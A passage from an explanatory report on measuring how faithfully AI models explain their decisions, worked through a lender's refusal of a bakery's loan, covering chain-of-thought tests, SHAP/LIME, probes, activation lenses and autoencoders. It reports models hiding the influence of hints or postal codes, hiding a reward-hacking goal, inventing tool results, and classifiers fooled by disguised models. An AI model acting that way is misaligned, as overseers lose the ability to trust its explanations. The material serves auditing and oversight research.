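In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) removed the knowledge in individual reasoning steps from the model's parameters. They took one sentence of a chain of thought at a time and trained the model to make it less probable, changing only layers that seem to store facts. Then they asked the original question again and told the model to answer directly, without a chain. They counted the chain as faithful if unlearning any one sentence changed the answer. They also checked that the model still gave its old answers to 20 other questions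 from the same set, because general damage to the model could also change the answer.

Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the questions, depending on the model and the dataset. In 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, it identified more chains as faithful than inserting an error did. Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower limit because an answer can stay the same even when the chain is faithful, if the unlearning failed or the model had another way to reach the answer.

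The test used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain. A changed answer can therefore show that the chain states knowledge the model used to answer, but not that the model needed to write that knowledge down.

People were poor at recognising the influential steps. Their ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning that step. A loan officer who picks the sentence that looks most important in a chain of reasoning may well pick the wrong one.

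A lender can use this method only if it has access to the model's parameters, and only for general knowledge. Unlearning can't remove the bakery's ratio, because the ratio comes from the file, not the parameters.

### Testing single steps and concepts

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models without access to their parameters. They removed one sentence of the chain at a time to see whether the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone to see whether it was enough for the same answer, which they call sufficiency. Their combined score is

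score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, removing a sentence from its written reasoning changed the answer 0.1% of the time (necessity), and a single sentence was enough to produce the answer 98.2% of the time (sufficiency). Its combined score was almost zero. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.87, with a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that o4-mini reasons genuinely and that GPT-5.4's written reasoning is decorative.

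The 1.6% figure looks suspicious. With two possible answers, a model that guessed would give the original one about half the time. A result this far below half suggests that the scoring program often failed to read an answer, in which case the 88.3% may be too high.

Low necessity can also be misleading. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on mathematics rose by 94 percentage points when it wrote a chain, yet removing a single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty take this to mean that individual steps are interchangeable. But chains contain repetition, and Lanham and colleagues found that they almost always state the answer near the end. Deleting the bakery's ratio has little effect if a later sentence still reads "coverage is too low, so decline".

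The results also depend on the test cases. Removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time for reviews with a single clear cue and 35% of the time for reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. A lender should therefore include files like the bakery's, with evidence on both sides, because a hopeless application will probably lead to a refusal however the chain is changed.

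*Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses a more controlled design. The model first fills in an intermediate structure, and a fixed rule determines what decision should follow from it. At the lender, the structure could be a short form that records whether the ratio is below the guideline and whether the applicant has missed payments. The tester checks that the recommendation agrees with the form, then edits the form and checks again. Agreement before the edit doesn't show that the model used the form, because it could have reached the same decision directly from the file.

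Suppose that 95 of 100 recommendations agree with the original form, but only 60 of those also follow the edited one. The stricter score is then 60%. The other 35 may not be a concern for the lender, because the edited form contradicts the accounts, and a model that goes back to the accounts and ignores the false entry is behaving sensibly.

Researchers can also test written reasoning by intervening inside the model. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five small open models with and without a written chain of reasoning and found internal features (roughly, concepts) that were active in both runs. Switching off these shared features made the answer much less probable, while switching off randomly chosen features had almost no effect. However, a large overlap between the two runs raised the chance of a large effect by only 8%, and some of the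 influential concepts never appeared in the written chain.

### Depending on the text and telling the whole story

An answer can depend on a chain of thought that leaves out an important cause. Suppose the model rejects the bakery's loan after its chain compares the ratio of 1.1 with the guideline of 1.25. If someone deletes the comparison, the model approves the loan, so the answer depends on the text. But when an identical application arrives from a wealthier district, the model adds that six years of trading justify an exception, and approves it. The postal code determines whether the model considers an exception, but neither chain mentions the postal code.

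A chain can also describe a model's reasoning fully without affecting its answer. Suppose a different model declines every application with a ratio below 1.25, ignores everything else in the file, and states this rule in its chain. If someone deletes the chain, the model still declines the bakery, because it can get the ratio from the accounts in the file. Tests that alter the chain would score this model worse than the one that favours wealthier districts, although an auditor would much rather have this model's explanations.

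Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure part of this gap. They work out which earlier steps each step logically needs. They then calculate how strongly the model's next step, or its answer, depends on those steps (D₂) and how strongly it also depends on other earlier text (D₁). The unfaithful share is

D₁ ÷ (D₁ + D₂)

If the refusal follows from the ratio and the guideline, but an earlier remark about the neighbourhood also makes "decline" more likely, the remark's influence counts towards D₁. With invented values of 0.3 for D₁ and 0.9 for D₂, the unfaithful share is 25%.

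Every term in this calculation takes the original question as given. If the postal code in the file affects the answer directly and leaves no trace in the chain, the score does not include that effect. The lender still has to change the postal code in the file to detect it.

### What can distort a result

Random variation can look like an effect of editing the input. If a model declines a file with probability p, two runs on the same input disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For a file that the model declines 90% of the time, this is 18%. A lender that runs each version once could see 18% of such answers change after an edit that did nothing. If the lender takes the majority answer from five runs of each version, the figure falls below 2%. For a borderline file that the model declines 70% of the time, it only falls from 42% to 27%, so the lender needs more runs or should directly compare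 the proportion of runs that decline the file before and after the edit.

The test that inserts an error adds more variation because the model generates the rest of the chain again. For a fair comparison, the tester should also cut the original chain at the same point and let the model continue without the error.

Rastogi's irrelevant sentences served as a control for edits to the input, and the same idea works for edits to the chain. Suppose the lender gets these results from 200 files (invented figures):

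| Change to the chain | Recommendations that change |
|---|---|
| None, just another run | 10 |
| Delete an irrelevant sentence of similar length | 16 |
| Delete the sentence about the ratio | 46 |

The evidence supports a net effect of the ratio on only 30 files, or 15%, because 16 recommendations also changed when the tester deleted something irrelevant. The lender might overstate the effect by reporting that the ratio affects 23% of recommendations.

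The wording of the prompt can matter too. When Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to say why each step was necessary, they found a necessity of 15.4%, against 14.1% with their standard prompt. They infer that faithfulness does not depend on the prompt. But the comparison used only 100 reviews, and the standard prompt had given 10.8% in their larger sample of 500, so differences of this size are weak evidence either way. A lender should try several wordings of the request for a final answer and report the range.

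Some edits produce text unlike the model's usual input, such as an argument that stops halfway. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on two sets of questions dropped slightly as the rows of dots grew longer, perhaps because the model had not been trained on such text. Zaman and Srivastava chose the three-dot version for their reply to Barez and colleagues because earlier work had found it more reliable than repeated filler.

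### Who decides what counts as a mention

Many tests use a program or another language model to decide whether an explanation mentions a factor. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three such classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning chains from 12 open models, taken from cases where the model had changed its answer to match a hint.

A keyword search found that 74.4% of the chains acknowledged the hint. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also checked the chains that the search did not flag. It was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 was used to judge whether each chain treated the hint as a reason for the answer. The keyword results for the separate types of hint average about 82%, which is inconsistent with the overall figure of 74.4%, so the comparison between the panel and Claude is safer.

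The classifiers differed most on hints that gave someone's opinion, where the panel method counted 97.3% of chains as acknowledging the hint and Claude counted 53.9%. For hints about how a grader would mark the answer, the figures were 80.6% and 77.7%. The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel method but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

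In a typical disputed chain, the model wrote that the professor had suggested B and that it had also arrived at B after careful analysis. The keyword search counted this as an acknowledgement. Claude did not, because the model presented the professor's opinion as incidental.

Young considers both readings defensible. We think the stricter one is more useful for a refusal letter. All these models had switched to the hinted answer, so a claim to have reached it independently is misleading.

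Nobody labelled Young's chains by hand, so the study cannot show which classifier was most accurate. A lender can check a random sample of its own explanations and use the results to correct the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

As an invented example, suppose a classifier reports mentions in 48% of explanations. The hand check shows that it detects 90% of real mentions but also reports a mention in 20% of the explanations that contain none. The corrected rate is (0.48 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 40%. If the detection and false alarm rates are close, the correction becomes unstable and the lender needs a better classifier.

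### When a test runs out of cases

Tests that use planted hints can become less informative as models improve. Mayne and colleagues pointed out that newer models follow these hints less often. If a hint changes only ten decisions in 1,000 and the explanations mention it in all ten cases, the mention rate is 100%, but the true omission rate could still be as high as 26% (with 95% confidence).

Tests that alter the chain have a similar problem when a model can answer without one. They also can't be used when the model writes no chain. In Basu and Chakraborty's experiments, GPT-OSS-120B gave only a one-token answer to 62% of medical questions, so the step tests could not assess those answers. A report that leaves out such cases covers only the explanations that were long enough to test.

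### Trying the tests on known cases

Researchers rarely know what produced an answer, which makes it hard to tell whether a faithfulness test works. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) proposed a measure called diagnosticity, the probability that a test gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, applied the idea to written explanations. They gave two copies of a model different false facts. For example, one copy learned that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. When someone asks whether she is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, and a good test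 should score it higher for the first.

They tried seven methods, including the four tests from Lanham and colleagues, on two models and four tasks. Choosing at random would give a diagnosticity of 0.50. No method beat that on every task with both models. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, as it did significantly better than chance in five of eight measurements, but it never scored above 0.61. On the task of checking simple facts, the same test could work with one model and fail with the other:

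| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 |

With Gemma, the filler test usually ranked the wrong explanation higher. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that such differences may arise because models react to unnatural text as well as to the missing content.

Tests that gave only a yes-or-no verdict did much worse than tests that measured changes in probability. On the fact-checking task, the filler test scored 0.008 with yes-or-no verdicts and 0.82 with probabilities. The gap is partly due to the scoring rule, which counts a tie as a failure. When a yes-or-no test gives both explanations the same verdict, it hasn't ranked the wrong one higher, but it still doesn't help the tester tell them apart.

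The study has weaknesses. Most of the explanations were synthetic, both main models were small, and the models did not always learn the false facts. In the analogy task, the models assigned the higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation less than half the time, so the "known" answers there may be wrong. The results mean that a lender has to check a test before relying on it, but they do not prove that the tests are useless for a large loan model.

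*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a related check of whether several measures ranked two models in an order established by other means. One measure, of whether the answer needed the written reasoning, found a statistically significant difference but ranked the models in the wrong order. The significant result showed that the measure had detected some difference between the models, but not that the difference was in faithfulness.

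A lender can create its own known case by instructing a test copy of the model to decline every application from one postal district and to write explanations that cite only the earnings ratio. If the lender's test fails to flag these explanations, it would probably miss a real bias too. Flagging them is weaker evidence that the test works, because a bias that a model learned in training may be harder to detect than a plain instruction.

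### A checklist for a valid test

Before the lender acts on a result, someone who did not build the explanation feature should confirm that the testers did the following:

1. They ran each version several times and reported how often the answers varied.
2. They repeated the whole procedure without an edit, including any step in which the model rewrites part of its chain.
3. They made an irrelevant edit of similar length in the same place.
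4. They read a sample of the edited files and chains, and removed any kind of edit that produced nonsense or contradictions.
5. They compared a random sample of the recorded answers and mentions with the full text by hand, since scoring programs make errors like those Rastogi found.
6. They used at least one test that changes the file and one that changes the chain.
7. They tried each test on explanations that they knew to be false.
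8. They reported how many cases the test could not assess and how many edits affected an answer.

The lender should not average the results of different kinds of test. If the recommendation depends on the chain but the chain omits the postal code, the refusal letter fails despite a good score on the chain test.

### Retesting after a change

A result applies only to the model, prompt, tools and type of case that the lender tested, and it can differ between modes of the same model. In Basu and Chakraborty's experiments, removing a sentence changed Grok-4's judgement of film reviews 7.2% of the time in its ordinary mode and 1.4% in its reasoning mode. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was about 40% for film reviews and 91% for mathematics.

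A more capable model does not necessarily have a more informative chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its behaviour is harder to detect from its chain of thought.

The lender should therefore keep using one model version if its supplier allows this, and repeat the full test before switching to another. It can compare the two versions directly by running the old files through both, but it also needs new files to decide whether the new version meets the 2% limit on misleading letters.

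The classifier that looks for mentions can also change. If its supplier updates it, the mention rate may rise or fall even though the loan model is the same. The lender can check for this by storing a set of explanations and running the old and new classifiers on them.

Small checks between full tests detect only large changes. If the share of misleading letters rises to 10%, a monthly sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If the share rises from 2% to 4%, that chance only goes from 45% to 71%, so the lender could easily miss the doubling for several months.

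## Feature attribution and readings of model internals

When a model's own reasons fail the tests, the lender can use another method to explain its outputs. LIME and SHAP compare the model's outputs on many inputs without looking inside it. Other methods examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a file. Both kinds of explanation can mislead a reader, as the model's written reasons can.

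### How LIME and SHAP score a loan file

LIME explains one output at a time. For the bakery's file, it would work as follows:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the file, with different figures or with some words deleted.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the probability of "decline".
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum to the results and report its weights as the scores.

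The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose the model refuses every application with an earnings ratio below 1.25. If LIME only tries ratios between 1.0 and 1.2, the model refuses every copy, and the ratio gets a score of zero even though it decided the case. If LIME tries ratios from 0.8 to 1.6, the ratio gets a high score. Bove and colleagues point out that users often don't understand such settings, or don't know they exist. LIME also generates the copies partly at random, so two runs on the same application can give different scores.

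SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. SHAP starts from a baseline, such as a typical application, and switches the features to the bakery's values one by one. A feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature is switched, taken over all possible switching orders.

The table gives invented probabilities of "decline" for two models and two features. For simplicity, the baseline is a single typical file, although SHAP usually averages over many.

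| Earnings ratio | Postal code | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bakery's | Typical | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Typical | Bakery's | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Bakery's | Bakery's | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In model A, switching the ratio first adds 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Switching it after the postal code adds 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. The ratio's score is the average, 0.40. The postal code adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.55 if it comes second, so its score is 0.35. The two scores add up to 0.75, the difference between the bakery's 0.85 and the baseline's 0.10.

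Model B has the same scores, because the ratio always adds 0.40 and the postal code always adds 0.35. Suppose the lender refuses every file with a probability above 0.40, and the baker raises her ratio to the typical level. The lender would approve her under model A, which gives 0.25, but refuse her under model B, which gives 0.45. A letter that used the SHAP scores to advise her would therefore be right with only one of the models.

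The baseline matters just as much. If the lender compares the bakery with a typical applicant from the same district, both files have the same postal code. In model A, the postal code's score then drops from 0.35 to zero, and the ratio's score rises to 0.60. The model is the same, but an auditor who sees only the new scores could conclude that it ignores the postal code.

Exact scores for 20 features would require 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, so SHAP programs usually estimate them from a sample. With a language model, the features are often single words or tokens, which may not mean much separately. For example, the model may refuse the bakery because "1.1" is less than "1.25", a reason that depends on both numbers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes methods that score pairs or groups of tokens for this reason.

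### Early failures and what remains of them

Researchers found serious faults in computed explanations before language models could write fluent ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer. If a heat map shows which parts of a picture mattered to the classifier, this should change the map completely. The maps from some methods, notably guided backpropagation, barely changed, so they could not have depended much on what the classifier had learned. Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed the test.

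Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest developer can build a model to deceive these methods. LIME and SHAP create artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real data. The researchers' model recognised such inputs and judged them by a harmless feature, but discriminated on real cases. A supplier could sell the lender a system that judges real applicants by postal code and artificial ones by the earnings ratio. The earlier tests with paired files are harder to fool if each file could pass for a real application.

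Feature attribution methods can also contradict each other, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem in 2022. Bove and colleagues explain that two methods can differ over which features matter most, how they rank, and even whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. Confused users may then trust whichever method is more popular, and a dishonest lender can choose the one with the least embarrassing result. Bove and colleagues add that LIME and SHAP can disagree even when both are faithful, because they rest on different assumptions and so measure slightly different things.

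Most of these experiments used image classifiers or small models of tabular data, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current language models. The causes of those failures persist, however, and newer theory has made some of them more precise. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof uses the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. If turnover and earnings rise and fall together, one version of a loan model may use turnover and the next may use earnings, with no loss of accuracy. A ranking that is faithful to each version will then change when the lender retrains the model.

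### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The best-known theoretical limit comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They asked whether someone who sees only a feature's score can tell how the model would respond to a small change in that feature. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for this file and the average output for the baseline. Linear means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, another common method.
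- **The feature varies continuously**, as earnings do, and the baseline includes values outside the range of the small change. The researchers say that the proof extends to features with enough separate values, but a yes-or-no feature has too few.
- **The type of model is flexible enough.** It must be able to behave in any of the ways in question near the file and follow a chain of straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.
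- **The user has no other information** that narrows down how the model behaves.

Suppose the lender wants a rule that looks at the score for earnings and decides whether higher earnings would help or hurt the bakery. Call the rule's worst-case chance of being right when they help its specificity, and its worst-case chance when they hurt its sensitivity. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

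A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can improve on that trade-off.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature. Completeness then makes the feature's score equal to the model's output for the bakery minus its average output for the baseline. If the model gives the bakery a 0.85 probability of "decline" and the average applicant 0.30, earnings get a score of 0.55. If the developer then changes only how the model treats firms that earn over $100,000, and the average rises to 0.85, the score for the bakery's earnings falls to zero, although the model still responds in the same way to small changes in them. These figures are invented, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any combination of score and local behaviour.

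The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that every SHAP score is misleading. It does not apply to linear models, where the scores are reliable, or to LIME, which is not complete and has the problems described above. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ordinary neural networks on eight datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted how the model responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

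Their alternative is to define the question and run the model many times, much as the lender did to find the $50,000 earnings threshold. Feature attribution can still help an auditor choose what to test. If a file has 60 entries and the postal code gets an unexpectedly high score, the auditor has a reason to test it. But a low score is a poor reason to skip testing an entry, and a refusal letter shouldn't present either score as showing what would have changed the decision.

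### Detecting a concept and changing it

A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in those activations. The lender could collect activations from 1,000 files, label each file by whether the applicant's district is rich or poor, and train a probe to tell the two apart.

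The usual check is to test the probe on new files. But even a perfect result would show only that the activations contain information about the district, which they almost certainly will if the file includes the postal code. A probe may recover information that the model encodes but does not use, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

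To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output. *Behemoth* (2026) describes a common way to do this, called activation patching. Applied to the postal code, it would have three steps:

1. Run the model on a copy of the bakery's file with a wealthy district's postal code, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original file.
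3. Run it on the original file again, but replace the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones.

If "decline" becomes "approve", the replaced activations carried information that affected the decision. The researcher should also patch in activations from a file that differs in an irrelevant way, for the same reason that Rastogi added irrelevant sentences. A patch can disturb the model merely by combining activations that don't normally occur together.

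Finding an influential part of a model does not always show a developer where to repair it. The *Behemoth* experiments used patching to locate where a model handled facts. Patching identified the layers where one editing technique worked best, but it was a poorer guide to fine-tuning, for which changing the last layers was more helpful.

An attribution graph covers more of the computation. To build one, researchers train a dictionary that breaks activations into features that each respond to something recognisable. They label each feature by looking at text that activates it strongly, then calculate how much the features contributed to one another and to the output for a particular input. Lindsey and colleagues used this method to find that Claude did not add 36 and 59 in the way it described.

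A graph of the bakery's refusal might run from "postal code" through "poor area" to "decline". The labels are people's or models' interpretations, so they also need checking, for instance by seeing whether switching off the "poor area" feature makes refusal less likely. Dictionaries also have gaps, and if no feature corresponds to the postal code's influence, the graph will not show that influence clearly.

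### The words a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a method that needs less computation, the Jacobian lens (J-lens). It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. They tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To build the lens, they measured how a tiny change in an activation at one layer affects the final layer. They averaged these effects over 1,000 varied prompts, so that the result reflects the model's general tendencies and not one particular text. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer. For an activation h, the lens calculates

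word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm is a rescaling step, W is the part of the model that converts its final activations into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

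They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer. This weighs against the objection that the "spider" component might already contain some of the answer "8".

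The swaps often failed in another experiment, in which the researchers changed a country, month, animal or number and asked various questions about it. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens before the swap, and numbers did particularly badly. A lender should therefore not expect the method to work well on an earnings ratio.

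A word in the lens may also have no effect on the task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and asked it either to name a famous author in the passage's language or to continue the text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both tasks. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the text in Spanish.

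When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed length, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when someone asked for the line length. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that routine processing can bypass the representations that the lens detects. If a loan model had learned to penalise a postal code routinely, an auditor using the lens might therefore miss it.

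The researchers do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model. It can list only single tokens, and some of its lists make no sense. It also omits the relations between words, so a list containing "poor", "district" and "decline" would not show that the first two caused the third. Still, the lens can reveal things that the output conceals. Researchers had trained one model to exploit biases in the system that rated its answers, and to hide this aim. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, but neither word appeared for a comparison model without that training.

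### Translating activations into sentences

The most recent methods turn activations into whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The first, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the original activation. Training rewards both for reducing the reconstruction error.

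The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ variance of the activations)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

These descriptions of a model's activations have led to discoveries. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was probably a native Russian speaker, so the researchers searched the training data and found English translations of questions paired with untranslated answers. In another case, the model was writing a couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference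 to the model's activations. The model then no longer used "rabbit" as the rhyme, but the method worked only about half the time.

But the training does not require the sentences to be true. If the verbaliser describes the bakery's refusal as "a café with weak earnings and two late payments", when the file shows a bakery with one late payment, the reconstructor might still recover the activation fairly well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs invent details, although these usually fit the general theme. The researchers trust a claim more when it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

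*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how well these descriptions separate true accounts from false ones. A model scored several candidate accounts of the same activation. It ranked the true account above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternatives were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four claims falsified, it ranked the true account higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. So a description can be clearly about the bakery's file and still be little help in deciding whether the model relied on one late payment or two.

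Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that further standard training makes descriptions of activations more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, on the range of activations that a description could fit instead of a single one. On three families of models, it kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

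*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs on tasks closer to an audit, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. In one task, a tool was broken and the model invented a result without admitting it. The descriptions sometimes revealed this with phrases such as "mock license records". A lender would want the same warning if its model claimed to have checked a company register that was offline. But scores on this test varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use it to compare versions of the method.

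Another of their tests also used planted hints. The model saw 30 questions with a black square next to the right option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. When it answered the last question wrongly, the researchers removed the square and asked again to see whether the square had caused the error. A judge then tried to work this out from the NLA's description alone. The researchers' improvements to NLAs raised most of their other scores but not this one, and training past step 100 of 500 did not help either. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

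*Would this change your answer?* (2026) supports that suggestion. It tested whether activation tools help an observer predict if an edit to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools tested, which included NLAs, did better than reading the conversation, even after another AI model worked overnight to improve how the observer used them. When an edit changed the behaviour, only 0.6% of NLA outputs explicitly stated that the edited factor caused it. The same kinds of tools did help uncover what researchers had trained into specially altered models. They seem more useful for suggesting what to look for than for showing what affected the behaviour in a particular case.

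A description of an activation is a verbal explanation by another model, so it needs the same tests as a self-explanation. If an NLA suggests that the model associates the bakery's district with risk, the lender should change the postal code and run the model again. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the descriptions by adding a short final phase of training in which a judge rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could check only claims about the text, so it could not check a claim about why the model refused the loan.

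### Access, cost and who can use the result

| Method | What it needs | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | Many runs of the model, preferably with probabilities | An auditor choosing factors to test; an officer deciding which entries to check |
| Probe | Activations, labelled examples and basic machine-learning skills | A developer checking whether a concept is present |
| Activation patching | The ability to change activations during a run, and carefully matched files | A developer locating a fault; a technical auditor testing for an influence |
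| Attribution graph | The weights, a costly dictionary and specialists to interpret it | A developer investigating a few important cases |
| J-lens | The weights and about 1,000 prompts to build it, after which each reading is cheap | A developer or technical auditor screening many files |
| NLA | The weights, two further language models and expensive training, unless someone has released an NLA for that model | A technical auditor looking for hypotheses |

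A lender that uses a commercial model over the internet can usually run only the first of these methods, and some suppliers do not provide the probabilities that make it efficient. Only the supplier can use the others, so the lender would have to ask for the results and the experiments that confirm them. With an open model, the lender can do the work itself or hire an outside specialist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained NLAs for several popular open models, so a lender using one of those models does not have to train its own, but applying an NLA to every token of a long file still takes a lot of computation.

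The baker can't do much with any of these results as they stand. She can't tell from a SHAP score of 0.35, or from the word "district" in a middle layer, whether she would get the loan if she earned more. The lender has to turn the finding into a claim about her file and test that claim before writing to her.

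## Building and training systems to explain themselves more reliably

A lender whose explanations fail the tests can redesign the system so that the explanation is used to make the decision, or keep the system and train the model to explain itself better. Redesigning gives the stronger guarantee but restricts what the system can do.

### Models whose rule anyone can read

The strongest guarantee comes from a model simple enough for a person to read in full. For small-business loans, it might be the following list, in which the first rule that fits decides the case (the rules are invented):

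1. If earnings cover debt payments at least 1.25 times and the firm has missed no more than two payments, approve.
2. If earnings cover debt payments at least 1.1 times and the firm has traded for ten years, send the file to an officer.
3. Otherwise, decline.

The bakery, with a ratio of 1.1 and six years of trading, falls under the third rule. The list is both the model and the explanation, so nobody has to ask the system for a reason. The officer can also see what would change the result. Earnings of $50,000 would lead to approval, and four more years of trading would send the file to her.

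Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that if an explanation matched a complicated model in every case, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and its reader can't tell which ones.

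Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. She argues that simple and complicated models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful entries, such as ages and payment histories. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted whether defendants would reoffend about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that has an undisclosed formula and has been used by American courts.

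This claim is harder to defend for free text and images. The bakery's accounts fit Rudin's description, but the officer's notes and emails do not. A lender can test the claim on its own loans by building a readable model, such as a rule list, and a complicated one from the same past cases and comparing them on newer ones. Suppose the complicated model is right about 9,100 loans in 10,000 and the rule list about 9,000 (invented figures). The lender then has to weigh the rule list's 100 extra mistakes against the misleading letters it would avoid. For refusals that are hard to reverse, the readable model seems the better choice unless the gap in accuracy is large.

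A long enough rule list can also be harder to follow than a compact neural network, as Zachary Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). In a list of 300 rules, the last one applies only if none of the other 299 does, so an officer can't understand it without knowing all of them. She can still trace a single decision, but she can no longer predict the list's decisions.

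People can read a rule without knowing why it works. For example, a rule that penalises firms with low rents may in effect penalise firms for being in poor districts. But an auditor who can see the rule knows to ask whether it does.

### Letting a program compute the answer

A rule list can't read an email. One compromise is for a language model to read the file and write a short program, which a separate engine then runs. Lyu and colleagues proposed a design of this type in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). For the bakery, the model might write:

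```
earnings = 44000
payments = 40000
ratio = earnings / payments
if ratio >= 1.25: approve
else: decline
```

The engine calculates 1.1 and returns "decline". The written steps produce this answer, because the engine has nothing else to work from. The officer can rerun them with different figures. The steps produce the system's recommendation only if the system takes it straight from the engine. A model that reads the engine's result and then writes the recommendation may not base it on that result.

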